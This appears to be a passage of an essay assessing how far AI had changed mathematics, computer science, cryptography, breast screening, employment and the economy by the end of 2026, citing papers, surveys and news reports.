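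OpenAI gave the proof to five physicists and mathematicians to assess. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) point out that a computer can check whether a formal proof is valid, but not whether it proves the theorem the company announced. OpenAI's theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed, and found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind it. The committee spent most of its effort on what the proof was about, whereas such experts used to spend most of theirs on whether an argument was valid.

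### Two assumptions of computer science

Theoretical computer scientists study how fast the work of solving a problem must grow as the problem gets bigger. They usually can't prove that a problem is hard, so they assume that a few well-studied problems are hard and work out what follows. In October AI disproved several of these assumptions.

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. Trying every triple in a list of 1,000 takes about 166 million checks. A better method sorts the list and then, for each number, moves two markers inwards from the ends to find a pair that cancels it. That takes about *n*² steps, or one million for the same list. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two of *n* places on a network. The standard method tries each place as a stopover for every pair, which takes about *n*³ steps. Researchers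 widely believed that nobody could lower either exponent by any fixed amount, however small. Bill Gasarch admits in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) that their best reason was that many people had tried and failed.

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, lowers the running-time exponents for the two problems to 1.9992 and 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened. The result will not make anyone's software run faster. For a list of *n* numbers, the new 3SUM exponent divides the work by *n*^0.0008, which saves about 1% for a million numbers even if the new method has no extra overhead. Halving the work would require a list of 2¹²⁵⁰ numbers, far more than there are atoms in the universe.

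Results that researchers had based on the assumptions have lost their support. Each of the two problems has 15 to 20 equivalents, for which the assumption also fails, and a paper that called some other task hard because 3SUM was hard no longer supports that conclusion. Later in October OpenAI, followed by Anthropic, also disproved the exponential-time hypothesis, on which researchers had based many more such results. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve a standard logic puzzle with *n* variables grows at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some fixed *c* above zero. Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast".

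These results owe much to earlier human work. For 3SUM and shortest paths, Vassilevska Williams and a doctoral student had already tried the approach Claude used, but their mathematical ingredients did not work, and Claude found ones that did. Experts had come very close and might soon have solved these problems themselves, which can hardly be said of the Riemann hypothesis.

### What it has done to researchers

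Häggström's *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026) reports that on 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, each solving a well-known open problem. About 45% came with Lean code. Three of the others were retracted because of a sign error, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Somebody still has to read and understand the several hundred remaining results and connect them to the rest of mathematics.

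Institutions were struggling with the volume of new papers. arXiv, the server on which most mathematicians and physicists post their papers, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, roughly twice as many as two years earlier. On 1 October it limited each submitter to two papers a month, which it described in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* as a stopgap in response to AI. Times Higher Education reported that submissions still rose to 42,152 in October. A limit per submitter does little when new people keep arriving and co-authors can take turns. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, listed 1,665 submissions for its 2027 edition, compared with about 800 for each of the previous two, even though it had limited authors to five submissions each. Other factors may have contributed to the growth, but the people who run arXiv and STOC blame AI.

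Young mathematicians are worried about their careers. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen in the previous couple of months. The survey measured what people expected rather than how many left, and worried people may have been more likely to respond. But almost all of them replied before OpenAI's release of 6 October, and all before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so young mathematicians may well be more worried now. Persiflage tells students that the goal of mathematics is to understand it, not to prove something first. By that standard there is more to do than ever, but universities have usually hired people for proving things first.

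### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

Most online security depends on calculations that are easy to do and hard to reverse. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in an instant, but nobody has published a practical way to recover them from the product. A mathematical weakness is a shortcut for reversing the calculation. Programmers can't patch it like a software bug, so users have to switch to a different system.

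In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses of this kind in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name any algorithm and are withholding their methods, but said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public. They also said the weaknesses did not affect the US standards agency NIST's newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics.

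Outsiders cannot yet judge how serious this is. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms in current use, The Record reported. The findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, according to the Financial Times, as cited by Bloomingbit. On 2 December three US federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), found no immediate and widespread threat, but the same day the NSA on its own called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

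Both could be true, because some secrets have to last. An attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them once a method becomes practical. The cryptographer Michele Mosca put the problem as a sum. Let *x* be the number of years for which data must stay secret, *y* the years it takes to switch to safe cryptography and *z* the years until somebody can break the old kind. There is a problem whenever

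x + y > z

Suppose a ministry's files must stay secret for ten years, switching to new encryption takes five years, and the old encryption is broken in 12. Everything the ministry sends under the old encryption in the last three years of the switch will become readable before its ten years are up. A shopper's card details would be safe, because they matter for a few years at most. AI that finds new mathematical attacks shortens the time until the old encryption is broken, and the only quick remedy is to switch faster.

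Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch to the new cryptographic standards forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, starting with critical systems. The NSA urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch. So far the visible effect of the findings is this change of schedule. It is firmly tied to AI, though secrecy makes it impossible to say how much the companies' researchers contributed. Moving to the new standards also carries a risk, because cryptographers have had much less time to attack them than RSA, which dates from 1977, and AI companies will presumably test their next models on the new standards.

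### A trial in breast screening

In medicine, the best evidence comes from a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, which Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Lancet*. The trial randomly assigned women either to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening in which radiologists used AI support. Because assignment was random, nothing else should differ between the groups, so the results are strong evidence of AI's effect. Radiologists caught 80.5% of cancers at screening with AI and 73.8% without it, with no increase in false alarms. Interim results had shown that AI reduced the work of reading the images by 44%.

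Cancers that appeared between screenings, the ones doctors most want to prevent, were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. If 100 cancers appeared between screenings in the ordinary group, a detection rate of 73.8% means that radiologists had caught 282 at screening. With AI, 88 appeared later, and a rate of 80.5% means that radiologists caught 363. They therefore found 29% more cancers at screening, but only slightly fewer appeared later. Some of the extra cancers may have been ones that grow too slowly ever to do harm. It will take years to find out whether AI saves lives here, but any screening programme that adopts the method can save radiologists' time now.

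The system in the trial is a narrow one, so this benefit did not have to wait for AGI.

### Jobs

The link to AI is much weaker in the job market. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This gap is large, but the workers were not randomly assigned to their jobs, and industries that use a lot of AI may be cutting back for other reasons, such as overhiring a few years earlier.

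Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to a report in Head Topics. If youth hiring is falling in both kinds of jobs, part of the decline in exposed jobs probably has the same general cause. The Canadian result makes it hard to attribute the whole 19% to AI, but it doesn't refute the American one, because the two countries' firms may use AI differently and a comparison with peers should remove some of the general decline.

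The gap is also consistent with US unemployment of only 4.0% in November 2026. If young people in the most exposed jobs would normally make up 2% of the labour force, a plausible share chosen for illustration, a 19% shortfall is less than 0.4% of all workers. Many of those people would have found other jobs or gone back to study. Unemployment on the scale that Amodei warned of would require job losses in many more occupations and age groups.

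Call centres are a more direct test, since chatbots do much the same work. Revelio Labs (2026), in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, put worldwide employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The fall began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. It amounts to about 2% a year, which firms could achieve by not replacing people who leave. In the Philippines, where the industry is a major employer, contact centres and similar firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to their industry association, as reported in The Straits Times. Some of the decline elsewhere may therefore reflect work moving to cheaper countries, but that alone would not reduce the worldwide total.

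### The economy, with and without users

AI affects the economy in two separate ways. People use it, which may make them more productive, and companies build it, which takes money, chips and electricity whether or not the result is useful.

AI use has not yet had a large effect on national output, as Todd noted in October. AI raised American output per hour by an estimated 1.4% over the three years from ChatGPT's release to the end of 2025, or less than half a percentage point a year. Productivity growth often varies by more than that from year to year for unrelated reasons, so a gain of this size could easily go unnoticed in the official figures.

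Xinhua reported that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, with 93% of it coming from data centres. At that rate, its customers spend about $430 billion a year on its data-centre products, more than four times what the leading AI developers were earning in the autumn. Not all of the chips go to those developers, but most of the money spent on AI is still an investment in expected future use.

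Companies are borrowing more of the money they spend on AI. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026, and the Bank of England warned that AI financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", Reuters reported. Financing is circular when, for instance, a chipmaker invests in an AI developer that uses the money to buy the chipmaker's chips. If AI earns less than lenders expect, losses could spread to people who have never used it.

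Those people are also already paying more for smartphones, partly because of AI. Supply agreements and orders for AI now take about half of the world's available memory-chip capacity, according to the market researcher IDC. IDC expects the average price of a smartphone to rise about 29% in 2026 and shipments of phones and PCs to fall about 14%, according to figures Android Authority reported in December. It expects about 180 million phones under $200 in 2027, compared with 533 million in 2025. The link to AI is well established, although memory makers also chose how much to expand and whom to supply first.

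Building AI appears to have created more American jobs than the layoffs companies have attributed to it have eliminated. In estimates that Fortune published in December, Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 such layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026, about 5,000 a month. It put construction work tied to data centres at 319,000 jobs above trend. But the layoff count leaves out people whom firms never hired because of AI, and the construction jobs last only until the data centres are built.

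### Which changes are dramatic

A reasonable test of dramatic progress is whether AI has, within a few years, forced most people in a field to change how they work or what they plan for. An astonishing result would not be enough on its own, but the change could be far smaller than an industrial revolution.

AI has dramatically changed mathematics and theoretical computer science. Within months, it has solved their most famous problems and overturned some of their basic assumptions. Their journals and conferences can't keep up, and young researchers are reconsidering their careers. Both professions are small, though, and few people outside them would have noticed a difference in their own lives. Programming has also changed dramatically at the AI companies, where Claude writes nearly all of Anthropic's code, but the evidence for other firms is weaker.

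AI's effect on cryptography already counts as a change for anyone who runs a sensitive network, because they now have to replace its security early. For everyone else, it is still a warning. If the weaknesses turn out to be expensive to exploit and the switch goes smoothly, most people will never notice, which would be the best outcome.

By the end of 2026, AI had not dramatically changed medicine. The Swedish evidence is good, but one successful screening method has not changed how most doctors work. Employment had not changed dramatically either, except perhaps for young people looking for a first job in an occupation exposed to AI, and even there it is uncertain how much AI contributed. The effects on output and productivity were far from dramatic.

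The market for memory chips is the hardest case. AI is the main cause of a two-thirds fall in the supply of cheap phones, which is dramatic for people who can't afford any other kind. But investors' belief in future AI is driving the fall. It would have happened with weaker models if investors had been equally hopeful, and it could end within a year or two if they lost confidence. It is therefore poor evidence for Pichai's claim that progress in AI itself would be changing people's lives by 2030.
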